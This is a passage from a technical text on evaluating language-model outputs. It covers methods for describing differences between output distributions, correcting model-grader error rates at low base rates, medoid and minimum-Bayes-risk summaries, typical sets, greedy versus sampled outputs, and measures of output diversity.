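Nobody can read 10,000 outputs carefully, and a reader may miss a pattern even in 50. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) used a model to suggest how two collections of texts differed. They gave a version of GPT-3 five texts from each collection and had it complete a sentence about how the second group differed from the first. Repeating this with different samples produced 60 candidate descriptions, such as "is more positive". A second model then tested each candidate on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each collection, and ranked the candidates by how well they distinguished the collections.

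The second step is essential because five texts per side is a small sample. If half of all texts in both collections have some trait, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that all five texts on one side have it and none on the other do. A text has thousands of describable traits, so a proposer can easily find a perfect-looking difference between two identical models. Zhong and colleagues tried their system on 54 pairs of collections whose differences people had already described. A 13-billion-parameter proposer with no special training and no second step came close to the human description for 7% of the pairs, even with five attempts at each. Adding the second step, with a model trained for that job, raised this to 31%. Training the proposer as well raised it to 61%, and a much larger trained proposer reached 76%.

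Later systems separate the two steps more strictly. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023), the user first states a goal, such as understanding a drug's side effects, to tie the proposed features to a task. The system then proposes features from one half of the texts and tests them on the other half. Dunlap and colleagues compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. GPT-4o proposes scales such as "formal to friendly", and two other models decide which answer in each pair ranks higher on each scale. Each of these models judges every pair twice, with the order swapped, because model graders tend to favour an answer for its position. If a grader's verdict changes with the order, the system records a tie for that grader. It then looks for new features in the pairs that the existing features don't explain.

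*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes its candidate features from a model's internal activity. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that breaks this activity into a large number of components, many of which correspond to something recognisable. The method counts how often each component is active in two sets of outputs and picks those with the largest gap. Kempf and colleagues compared this approach with model-written proposals on 500 held-out prompts and found them about equally accurate. The autoencoder's findings were usually more literal, though, such as more pipe and hyphen characters where the other method found more tables.

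Kempf and colleagues also show why one score for each proposed feature is not enough. They measure how often a feature appears in either answer and how often, when it does, it points to the right model. For the model trained on risky financial advice, "gives harmful advice" appeared on only 3.4% of the prompts but pointed to the right model every time. A feature that appeared on every prompt and pointed to the right model 51.7% of the time would have the same net difference, 3.4 points. The harmful advice is the more important finding, but the two features would tie in a ranking by net difference.

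*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses a blind test to check proposed differences between two sources of answers. A model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes one difference between the sources. Another model receives that description and a single held-out answer, with its source hidden, and scores which source the answer fits better. The description passes if the scores separate the sources better than chance, after a correction for the number of descriptions tested. All answers to one prompt are used either for proposing descriptions or for testing them, because near-copies of the answers used to propose a description could otherwise help it pass.

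To test the method, Pope and colleagues instructed one copy of a model to adopt one of 36 personas, and ran it four times for each persona. The method recovered the persona in all 144 runs, according to a model grader that agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. The result is good, but the test was easy because a run counted as a success if any one of up to 35 surviving descriptions matched, and an explicit instruction probably changes the outputs far more than a typical model update does.

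Without such tests, most proposals may be wrong. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined several model-driven methods on questions such as when a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. These methods relied on the proposing model's own judgement. The researchers retested every claim with 100 new queries and estimated that between 40% and more than 95% of the claims were false, depending on the method. They then reserved half of the queries for testing and required stronger evidence when a method was allowed to make more claims. This reduced the share of false claims to around the 10% target but also lost 36% of the true discoveries. Three of the five tasks involved images, so the exact figures may not carry over to text.

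Testing removes false proposals but can't supply a feature that nobody proposed. VibeCheck compared GPT-3.5's answers with human ones and found most of the differences that 200 annotators had listed, but it missed that GPT-3.5 makes up facts. Dunlap and colleagues suspect a weakness in the model that proposed the differences, which was also a GPT model. Kempf and colleagues tested two methods on a model trained to assume that its user is a woman, and neither detected the assumption. They found that few of their prompts gave the model a reason to reveal it, and that the model rarely did so even on those.

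### How often model graders are wrong

A grader can miss real cases or flag outputs that aren't real cases, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these mistakes. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the grader flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of all other outputs that it flags, and *specificity* is one minus that rate.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines when a model grader is worth using. Someone with a fixed number of human labels could use them to measure the grader's errors and correct its verdicts on a huge set of outputs, or could skip the grader and count the human labels. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, none of seven model graders was accurate enough for its corrected verdicts to beat the human count, though newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came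 closer. This is a hard test because preferences are partly a matter of taste. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the fairly small GPT-4.1-mini did better than the human count.

The accuracy a grader needs depends on how common the feature is. Under the formula from Lee and colleagues, a grader that is equally reliable on outputs with and without the feature breaks even at 85% accuracy if half of the outputs have the feature, and at 99% if only 1% do.

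Graders can miss much more in use than tests of single answers suggest. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's conversational agent for ordering food and drink. In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, of which the automatic quality gate caught two. The gate did worst on problems that only show up across several turns, such as a wrong item in the basket or a "confirm" that refers to an offer three turns back. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier research on single answers, in which GPT-4 and Claude found far fewer errors than people did.

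The model grader had flagged many of these problems. Over 220 test conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faulty baskets or order confirmations. But its form had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalisation), so it scored 113 of these under "brand voice". Fifteen of the 30 recurring problems that people found had no heading on the form. The gate didn't use any of the scores and failed a conversation only for a crash or a broken hard-coded rule, so a better grader would not have changed which conversations failed. These are small numbers from one company, and nobody knows how common it is for a grader's findings to be lost in this way, but they are a reason to test every step from output to reported rate.

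### Grader errors when the behaviour is rare

Suppose 0.01% of outputs are harmful, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, both of which would be excellent for a model grader. Among a million outputs, 100 are harmful, and the grader flags 90 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The total is roughly 1,090 flags, or 0.109% of outputs, which is about 11 times the true rate. Only about 8% of the flags are correct.

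In symbols, let $R$ be the true rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-positive rate. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the flagged rate $p$ is the sum of the correct flags and the false ones, and solving for $R$ gives the correction:

$$p = sR + f(1-R) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \hat R = \frac{p - f}{s - f}$$

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the correction in this form for failure rates. The correction is usually called the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, after a 1978 paper about screening tests. In the example, the estimate is (0.00109 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.0001, which is the true rate.

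At ordinary rates, the correction works well even with a poor grader. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%, using 1,000 graded outputs and 200 human labels. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, whatever that value was, while the uncorrected intervals almost never contained it.

At low rates the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a tiny error in the false-positive rate $f$ ruins the result. If the tester believes that $f$ is 0.09% rather than 0.10%, the estimate doubles to 0.021%. At 0.11%, it is negative. No realistic calibration set can measure $f$ that precisely. A sample of 10,000 harmless outputs would produce about ten false flags on average, but it could easily produce seven or thirteen, which would put $f$ at 0.07% or 0.13%.

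The variance formula that Lee and colleagues use makes the cost clear. With $n$ graded outputs, and human labels for $m_0$ harmless and $m_1$ harmful ones, it is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) = \frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-R)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + R^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right]$$

When $R$ is small, the last term hardly matters. The middle term doesn't shrink as $R$ does, and grading more outputs doesn't reduce it. With 10,000 labelled harmless outputs, it alone causes a standard error of 0.035 percentage points, or 3.5 times the true rate. Reducing that to half the true rate would take about 500,000 labels. A team could get the same precision by labelling 40,000 random outputs by hand, without a model grader.

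*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that if the grader is little better than chance, $s - f$ is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies every error. The paper also considers PPI++, which avoids this division by starting from the average of the human labels and using the grader only to adjust it. But at a rate of 0.01%, a random sample of 10,000 human labels would contain about one real case, too few for a reliable average.

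The correction can also hide a rare behaviour completely. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar. On labelled pairs, the model misclassified 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. The paper therefore set the corrected rate to zero whenever the model classified fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar. Because that estimate comes from only 94 pairs, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%, so a corrected rate of zero doesn't mean that similar pairs never occur.

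Grader errors can also distort comparisons between models. Lee and colleagues note that a response's length or style may cause such errors, and two models can differ in both. If the grader's false-positive rate were 0.1% for one model and 0.2% for another, the second would appear almost twice as harmful even if their true rates of harmful output were equal.

A remedy that takes much less work is to check every flag again. In the example, people would read 1,090 outputs and confirm 90. Dividing 90 by a million and then by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives 0.01%, now with a standard error of about 0.001 percentage points. The second check has to be very reliable, since a checker who wrongly confirmed even 1% of the false flags would add ten to the count. Another model may not be reliable enough, because it could repeat the first one's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had a second reviewer try to refute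 each suspected problem in one batch, and only 85 of 147 survived.

Checking the flags a second time can't find the ten harmful outputs that the grader missed, because they are scattered among nearly 999,000 unflagged ones. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged outputs would have only a 1% chance of containing any of the ten. So the tester usually has to estimate sensitivity from harmful outputs collected or written for the purpose. The correction still works when the calibration set has far more failures than normal, as Lee and colleagues show, but only if the grader is as likely to flag those failures as it is to flag natural ones. Failures written as test cases are often more blatant, which makes the sensitivity look too high and the corrected rate too low. Without a trustworthy estimate of sensitivity, the confirmed flags show only that the rate in the sample was at least 0.009%.

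## Describing the typical output

Once the tester has chosen a feature and checked the grader, the simplest way to describe a sample is to report what the model usually produces. For a score such as length, the usual summaries are the mean and the median (the middle value). If nine answers have 100 words each and a tenth has 2,000, the mean is 290 words and the median is 100. The median is closer to what a user will get, while the mean is right for estimating the total amount of text. Labels such as "refusal" or "Elara" can't be averaged, so the usual summary is the most common label, or *mode*.

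Neither approach works for whole texts, because nobody can average them and long outputs almost never repeat word for word. But one can pick the sampled output that is closest on average to all the others, which statisticians call the *medoid*. For outputs $y_1, \dots, y_N$ and a distance $d$ between texts, it is

$$y_{\text{medoid}} = \arg\min_{y_i} \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} d(y_i, y_j)$$

Suppose we ask a model for a six-word story idea five times and get the texts below. We measure the distance between two texts by counting the positions at which their words differ.

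| Output | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 | To 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A boy finds a lost dog | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2.25 |
| 2. A boy saves a lost dog | 1 | – | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2.75 |
| 3. A girl finds a lost dog | 1 | 2 | – | 2 | 6 | 2.75 |
| 4. A boy finds a lost key | 1 | 2 | 2 | – | 6 | 2.75 |
| 5. Two old ships race home tonight | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | – | 6.00 |

Output 1 is the medoid, and output 5 is an outlier because its average distance from the others is high. These results depend on the choice of distance. If ideas with the same main character count as identical, the three ideas about a boy tie as medoids. For longer texts, a common distance is one minus the cosine similarity of the embeddings, which reflects the embedding's mixture of topic, wording and tone.

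### The link to minimum Bayes risk decoding

Researchers in machine translation use almost the same calculation to decide which output to return to the user. *Minimum Bayes risk* (MBR) decoding, which *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) credits to Kumar and Byrne in 2004, picks the text with the highest expected similarity to whatever else the model might write. Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025), in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, write it as

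$$y_{\text{MBR}} = \arg\max_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}\,[u(h, Y)]$$

where $h$ is a candidate text and $u$ is a *utility*, usually a similarity score. No program can go through every possible text. In practice, as *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) describes, it draws one sample and uses it both as the list of candidates and as the texts to compare them with. If the utility is the negative of a distance, the winner is the medoid.

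Other choices of utility give the other summaries. If $u$ is 1 when two final answers match and 0 otherwise, the selected answer is the mode, so *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) treats majority voting among a model's answers as a form of MBR. For numbers, penalizing the squared difference gives the mean, and penalizing the absolute difference gives the median.

The mean need not be one of the sampled values. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* applies the same idea to outputs that a program can convert into a structured form, and computes a best answer that may not match any sampled output. In the paper's tests, this answer beat the best sampled text. The method is useful for answering a question, but for describing a model, the medoid has the advantage of being something the model actually wrote.

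A medoid from a small sample may differ from one run of the test to the next. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves under certain assumptions that the expected utility of the MBR choice approaches the best possible value at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ for $n$ comparison texts, so halving the shortfall takes about four times as many comparison texts. The guarantee covers the chosen text's utility but not its wording, so two samples can have quite different medoids that are about equally central.

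### Why the most probable text is not typical

The text to which a model gives the highest probability can be very different from its typical output. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of $0.6^{100}$, or about $7 \times 10^{-23}$. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less likely, but there are about $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ such sequences, so together they have a probability of 8%. About 97% of runs have between 50 and 70 heads.

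The effect also appears in shorter sequences. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of tossing a coin 20 times when it has a 70% chance of landing heads. All 20 tosses land heads in 0.08% of runs, while 13, 14 or 15 land heads in over 53%.

Information theory has a name for the sequences that do turn up. The *information content* of a sequence $y$ is $-\log_2 p(y)$, which is larger for less probable sequences. The *typical set* contains the sequences of length $T$ whose information content per toss is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of its average, the entropy $H$:

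$$\left| -\frac{1}{T}\log_2 p(y) - H \right| < \varepsilon$$

For the 60% coin, $H$ is 0.971 bits. A run with exactly 60 heads has 0.971 bits per toss. A run of all heads has 0.737, so it falls outside the typical set for any margin below 0.234. As $T$ grows, the probability that a run falls in the set approaches 1.

Text behaves similarly. If the likeliest token has a probability of 0.9 at each of 200 steps, a sampled text will contain about 20 tokens that were not the likeliest choice. The theorem does not strictly apply, because it assumes a process that never ends, as Meister and Pimentel acknowledge, and a language model stops at its end token. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) proves a related result for language models, which is that sufficiently long sampled texts almost always fall in a typical set that is a tiny fraction of all grammatical texts. However, membership depends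 only on a text's probability, so a biography of Elara and one of Elias can both belong. The typical set therefore explains why the most probable text is a bad example, but it can't be used to choose a good one.

### Loops, empty answers and later models

Researchers ran into this problem when they tried to improve text by maximising its probability. Holtzman and colleagues used *beam search*, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step and extends them. Given the opening of a news story about unicorns, GPT-2 repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. The researchers found that for most phrases, each repetition made the next one more probable. When they made the search more thorough by keeping 64 or more partial texts, two versions of GPT-2 produced no text.

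Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, propose that people find a text natural when its information content is close to the model's average. They tested this on stories by GPT-2 and news summaries by another model, with 200 texts per generation method for each task and five people rating each text. Texts within one standard deviation of the average scored higher than those outside it. But fewer than 5% of the texts were too improbable to fall within this range, so the experiment mainly shows that people dislike overly predictable text.

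*Locally Typical Sampling* proposes a sampling method based on typicality. At each step, it keeps the tokens whose information content is closest to the average for that step, until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. The evidence that this improves text is weak. For stories from a larger GPT-2 model, the average human ratings for all the methods tested fell between 4.09 and 4.15, with standard errors of 0.02.

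A model's most probable output can be bad even if the model is perfect. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives the example of a scientific paper with $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, where a tiny share of the training examples are one of ten bad outputs instead. Each good abstract has a probability of less than $10^{-30}$. If even one training example in a trillion is bad, the most probable output will be a bad one, though sampling from the model will almost never produce it.

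Conversely, the most probable output can be better than a typical one. Suppose each word of a 100-word story has a 10% chance of a spelling mistake. The most probable story has no mistakes, but the average sample has ten, and only about one in 38,000 has none. (Yoshida and colleagues give this probability as $10^{-100}$, which seems to be an error, since $0.9^{100}$ is about 0.00003.) Someone who judged the model by its most probable story would conclude that it never makes spelling mistakes.

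Instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests paired with full answers, reduced these failures but did not remove them. Yoshida and colleagues searched exhaustively for the most probable response to each of 1,000 prompts. It was empty for 70.7% of the prompts with the base model LLaMA-7B, compared with 16% and 7.7% with two instruction-tuned versions, Alpaca and Guanaco. According to *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), when a tuned model's most probable response was not empty, it was usually good, and empty responses were more common for open-ended requests. These are small models from 2023, and the percentages may be very different for current models.

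Loops reappeared in the long written working of reasoning models. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open models problems from a mathematics competition and counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. Several instruction-tuned models rarely looped, but all the reasoning models looped at low temperature. Under greedy decoding, the small OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on. Pipis and colleagues blame imperfect learning, because a small model that had copied its teacher exactly would loop no more often than the teacher.

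### What the greedy output says about samples

Many testers use the greedy output as a model's typical answer because it takes only one run. *The Token Not Taken* points out that a repeatable output isn't necessarily a good one. The greedy output is the mode, or most probable answer, when the answer is a single token such as "yes" or "no", but it may not be for longer answers, as in the Elara and Elias Thorne example.

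Greedy decoding also hides how close the choice was, as in Miller's true/false test. If a model's first word decides whether it refuses, and the chance of refusal is 60% on every prompt, a greedy test reports a refusal rate of 100%. (A greedy test can also miss harmful outputs that appear only rarely in samples.)

On tasks with right answers, the greedy output is often better than a typical sample. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared greedy scores with the average of 16 to 128 samples at temperature 1. On the programming test HumanEval, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 58.5% with greedy decoding and averaged 31.8% with sampling. The gap was smaller for GPT-4-Turbo, which scored 89.6% with greedy decoding and averaged 84.1% with sampling. A likely reason for the gap is that sampling has a small chance of picking a bad token at each step, and these chances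 add up over many steps, as they did in GPT-2's plain sampling.

On some benchmarks, sampling did about as well as greedy decoding or slightly better. Most models scored slightly higher with sampling on AlpacaEval, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a win rate of 29.2% with sampling and 26.8% with greedy decoding. *EVALOOOP* (2025) tested how many rounds of a repeated programming task 13 models could sustain, and the averages were 6.38 with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling.

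Even when the averages agree, the greedy answer to a single question can be unrepresentative. In an example from Song and colleagues, Qwen2-7B-Instruct correctly answered a word problem about the price of karate classes with greedy decoding, but 89% of 128 samples were wrong. The greedy answer was also reached by faulty reasoning, since the model subtracted a price of 6 dollars from 10 classes and got 4, which happened to be the right number.

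### When a typical value misleads

An average can describe an output that never occurs. If half the answers to a prompt are 20-word refusals and half are 400-word explanations, the mean length is 210 words. The median is no better, because it falls between the two lengths if the groups are equal in size and moves to 20 or 400 words if one group is slightly larger.

The medoid is always a real output, but it can be odd. In an example from Eikema and colleagues, a customer's router keeps failing, and the prompt asks for either a list of steps or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. Of six candidate replies, two are lists, three are emails and one mixes the two formats. Standard MBR picks the mixed reply because it has something in common with all the others, even though it breaks the instruction.

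When a set of outputs mixes several types, such as statements and questions or lists and paragraphs, the output MBR chooses from the whole set may not be the one it would choose within a single type. In a test on 3,000 sets built to mix types in this way, the two choices matched in only 36% of sets under one common similarity score and 48% under another. The problem is probably rarer in ordinary samples. Grouping the outputs first and finding a medoid for each group avoids it.

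The mode has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't show what the other outputs are like. A model that complies 55% of the time "usually complies", but it also refuses nearly half of all requests. In a small sample, the less common behaviour may even appear more often. If the true compliance rate is 55%, a sample of 20 outputs has a 25% chance of containing more refusals than compliant answers and a 16% chance of a tie. When there are many categories, the most common one may be rare. "Aldric Wayfarer" was the most frequent name in Voss's test of wizards, but it appeared in only 18 of the 100 answers.

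Averaging over different kinds of prompts causes a similar problem. A model that scores 5 out of 5 for warmth when it consoles someone and 1 when it explains a tax form averages 3, but it may never write a moderately warm answer. *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (2023) ran Llama-2 7B 32 times on each of 1,695 test cases at temperature 0.9. The model failed 266 cases every time, passed 224 every time and gave mixed results on the other 1,205. It is better to report a typical value for each kind of prompt and how much scores vary between prompts of that kind.

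### Presenting typical cases

A fair presentation shows several outputs and gives the share of the sample each one represents. For the router prompt, a report on 100 runs might contain the following table (the counts and replies are invented).

| Group | Share | 95% interval | Medoid of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email only | 55% | 45–64% | "My router drops out every hour. Please send a replacement." |
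| Steps only | 30% | 22–40% | "Restart the router, then install the latest firmware." |
| Both formats | 15% | 9–23% | "Try a restart. If that fails, send the shop this email." |

The shares show that the third reply is a real but less common kind of answer. A medoid shows little of the variety within its group, so it helps to add two or three outputs drawn at random from each group. Whoever prepares the table should decide how to pick the examples before reading the outputs, because people tend to remember the funniest or most alarming ones. Outputs that fit no group should appear as "other", with their share, so that the percentages add up to 100.

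Showing several outputs may also affect how much people trust a model. Reif and colleagues cite a study by Swoopes and colleagues in which seeing a single response encouraged undue trust, while seeing several helped users understand that the model's answers are probabilistic. Reif and colleagues also warn that even hundreds of outputs can miss an uncommon kind of answer, so the model may give more kinds of reply than the three in the table above.

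## Measuring how much outputs vary

Two models can have the same typical output but differ greatly in how often they depart from it. There are many measures of variety, and they sometimes rank the same two models in opposite orders. Variety is easiest to measure in names, because a program can count them without a grader.

Suppose we ask a model 100 times to name a character. One name comes up 50 times, others come up 20, 10, 10, 4 and 2 times, and four more come up once each. The sample contains 10 distinct names, but that count gives a name seen once the same weight as the name seen 50 times. An *effective number* takes frequency into account. It is the number of equally common names that would be as varied as the sample. One version uses the entropy $H$ and another uses the chance that two random draws match:

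$$D_1 = e^{H} \;\text{ with }\; H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad D_2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of name $i$. The entropy is 1.52, which gives an effective number of 4.6. The chance that two draws match is 0.31, which gives an effective number of 3.2.

Ecologists, who count species instead of names, call these *Hill numbers*. The distinct count has order 0, the entropy version has order 1 and the matching version has order 2. A system with a Hill number of $h$ is as diverse as one with $h$ equally abundant species (*Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology*, 2025).

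Higher orders give more weight to common names, so the choice of order can change which of two models counts as more varied. A second model that gives four names 25 times each scores 4 on all three measures. The first model is more varied by the distinct count (10) and by entropy (4.6), but less varied by matching (3.2). A novelist who samples repeatedly to collect a list of names should care most about the distinct count, while a developer who worries that two users will get the same name should look at the matching chance.

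### Missing names and sample size

Statisticians call the total probability of the answers absent from a sample the *missing mass*. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem of estimating it to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Their solution, the *Good–Turing estimator*, is the number of answers seen exactly once, divided by the sample size. Here it gives 4/100, an estimated 4% chance that the next name will be new. This works because, if we set aside one of the 100 names at random, it will be missing from the other 99 only if it was one of the four names seen once, which happens 4% of the time.

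The estimate is rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its mean squared error for $n$ samples is about $0.61/n$ in the worst case, which means a typical error of 8 percentage points with 100 samples. The error is probably smaller here, because a few common names hold most of the probability. For larger samples, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a bound that holds for any distribution and implies that with 1,200 samples, the missing mass has at most a 5% chance of exceeding its average by 5 percentage points or more. Neither result shows how many names make up the missing 4%.

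The other figures also depend on the sample size. Suppose the six most common names have exactly the probabilities seen in the sample, and 40 rare names share the remaining 4% equally. Samples of different sizes would then give the following results on average. (The effective numbers come from the average entropy and the average matching chance.)

| Names drawn | Distinct names | Effective number (entropy) | Effective number (matching) | Estimated chance that the next name is new |
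|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 19% |
| 100 | 9.7 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 4.0% |
| 1,000 | 31 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 1.5% |
| No limit | 46 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 0% |

The distinct count keeps rising until the sample contains all 46 names, so it means little without the sample size. The matching number hardly changes after 100 draws, since rare names rarely match. The entropy number is too low in small samples. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) describes a correction by Chao and Shen that uses the Good–Turing estimate to allow for unseen answers. For the original sample of 100 names, the correction raises the entropy number from 4.6 to 5.1, close to the true value of 5.0 in this invented population. Even with this correction, anyone comparing two models should draw the same number of outputs from each.

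### Overlap in wording

For longer texts, a program can count shared n-grams instead of whole answers. *Distinct-n*, which *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) defines for a group of outputs to one prompt, is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number of n-grams:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

The five story ideas about lost dogs and old ships in the previous section contain 25 pairs of neighbouring words, of which 15 are distinct, so their distinct-2 is 15/25, or 0.60.

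This ratio falls as texts get longer, because words recur. If a program picks words at random from a list of 1,000, the first 100 words will have a distinct-1 of about 0.95 and the first 10,000 will have 0.10, although the program is equally varied throughout. A model that writes long answers therefore looks more repetitive than one that writes short answers. *Expectation-adjusted distinct-n*, also given in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, divides the number of different n-grams by the number expected if all possible n-grams were equally likely. With $V$ possible n-grams and $G$ n-grams in the outputs, that number is

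$$V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{G}\right]$$

The adjustment works perfectly for the random words but only partly for real text, because some words are far more common than others. It also does almost nothing for longer n-grams. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10 billion possible pairs, so the expected number of repeats among 10,000 pairs is close to zero, and the adjusted score is almost the same as the plain one. Cutting all outputs to the same length is more reliable, although it discards the ends of the longer ones.

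*Self-BLEU* comes from machine translation, where BLEU measures how many of a text's n-grams also appear in reference translations. Self-BLEU scores each output with the other outputs as references and takes the average:

$$\text{self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{BLEU}\big(y_i, \{y_j : j \neq i\}\big)$$

A high score means low variety. A larger sample contains more references, which makes a match more likely, so 100 outputs can score as less varied than 10 from the same model.

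Both measures capture only differences in wording, so a model can get a nearly perfect score by paraphrasing one idea ten times or by producing random words.

### Distances between embeddings

Embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, should make paraphrases look similar. The most common way to use them is to average the distance between every pair of outputs:

$$\text{mean distance} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} \big(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\big)$$

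where $e_i$ is the embedding of output $i$. This average can't distinguish a few tight groups from an even spread. Suppose one model writes two unrelated stories with a distance of 1 between them, and repeats each story five times. Of the 45 pairs, 25 have a distance of 1 and the rest have a distance of 0, so the mean is 0.56. A second model writes ten different stories, each at a distance of 0.56 from all the others. The mean distance is the same, though the first model has two stories and the second has ten.

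The *Vendi score* tells these models apart. *The Vendi Score* (2022) defines it from a table $K$ that holds the similarity of every pair of outputs, with 1 for identical texts. Dividing the table by the number of outputs and computing its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ gives a set of numbers that sum to one, like probabilities. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

$$\text{Vendi score} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

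The eigenvalues act as the shares of separate themes. The first model has two eigenvalues of 0.5 and a score of 2. The second has one eigenvalue of 0.5, nine of 0.056 and a score of 6. If different names are treated as completely dissimilar, the formula reduces to the entropy-based effective number, so the 100 names score 4.6. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to the other Hill numbers.

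The Vendi score depends on the similarity function and the sample size. In the example, the second model's ten stories score 6 rather than 10 because the embedding gives each pair a similarity of 0.44. Some embeddings give even unrelated texts a similarity well above zero, so ten stories with nothing in common could also score 6. A hundred stories with the same pairwise similarity would score about 25.

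*One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) shows how much such choices matter. For 73 website designs, the order-2 Vendi score was 12.0, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.1 to 15.0. Analysing only the top part of each page raised the score to as much as 16.3. Sorting the sites into six types, and counting each site that fitted none as its own type, gave effective numbers of 8.0 by entropy and 6.0 by matching. The paper also warns against using the ordinary bootstrap for these measures, because the duplicates it adds make the sample look less varied than it is.

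Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures, using an older scheme that splits diversity into three parts:

- variety, the number of groups;
- balance, how evenly the items are spread over the groups;
- disparity, how different the groups are from each other.

The number of distinct names among the 100 measures variety, and the effective numbers combine variety with balance. None of them measures disparity, so Elara and Elena count as no more alike than Elara and Marcus.

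For each part, Su and colleagues built series of five 10,000-item datasets in which only that part increased, and checked whether each measure put the five in the right order. Six measures passed a strict test for all three parts on artificial data, but none passed it on sentences from Wikipedia. On the Wikipedia sentences, the mean distance did worse than several alternatives, and its average rank correlation with the true order was about half its value on the artificial data. Graph entropy, which builds a network from the embeddings, did best on these sentences with an average correlation of 0.88, and the Vendi score reached 0.77. No measure responded to only one of the three parts.

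Su and colleagues advise against using the mean distance at all. That may be too strict, because the measure did poorly on variety and balance with the study's main embedding model but reasonably well on both with another. The study also used very large sets of single sentences, while testers often have a few dozen long answers to the same prompt, and the measures could rank differently on such sets.

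### Token entropy and the branching factor

A tester who can see a model's token probabilities can measure variety without comparing texts. In the first section's example, where the next token is Elara, Elias or Mara, the entropy at temperature 1 is 0.83, which is equivalent to 2.3 equally likely tokens. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, extend this idea to whole texts. If $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the complete output and $N$ is its length in tokens, the *branching factor* is

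$$B = \exp\left(\frac{H(Y)}{N}\right)$$

The branching factor is the effective number of choices the model has at an average step. Calculating the entropy of the outputs, $H(Y)$, exactly is impossible because it would require every possible text, so Yang and colleagues estimate it from 50 sampled outputs per prompt. For short outputs, they add up the entropy at each step. For long ones, they use the negative log-probability of the sampled tokens, which takes much less compute and approaches the same per-token average as texts get longer.

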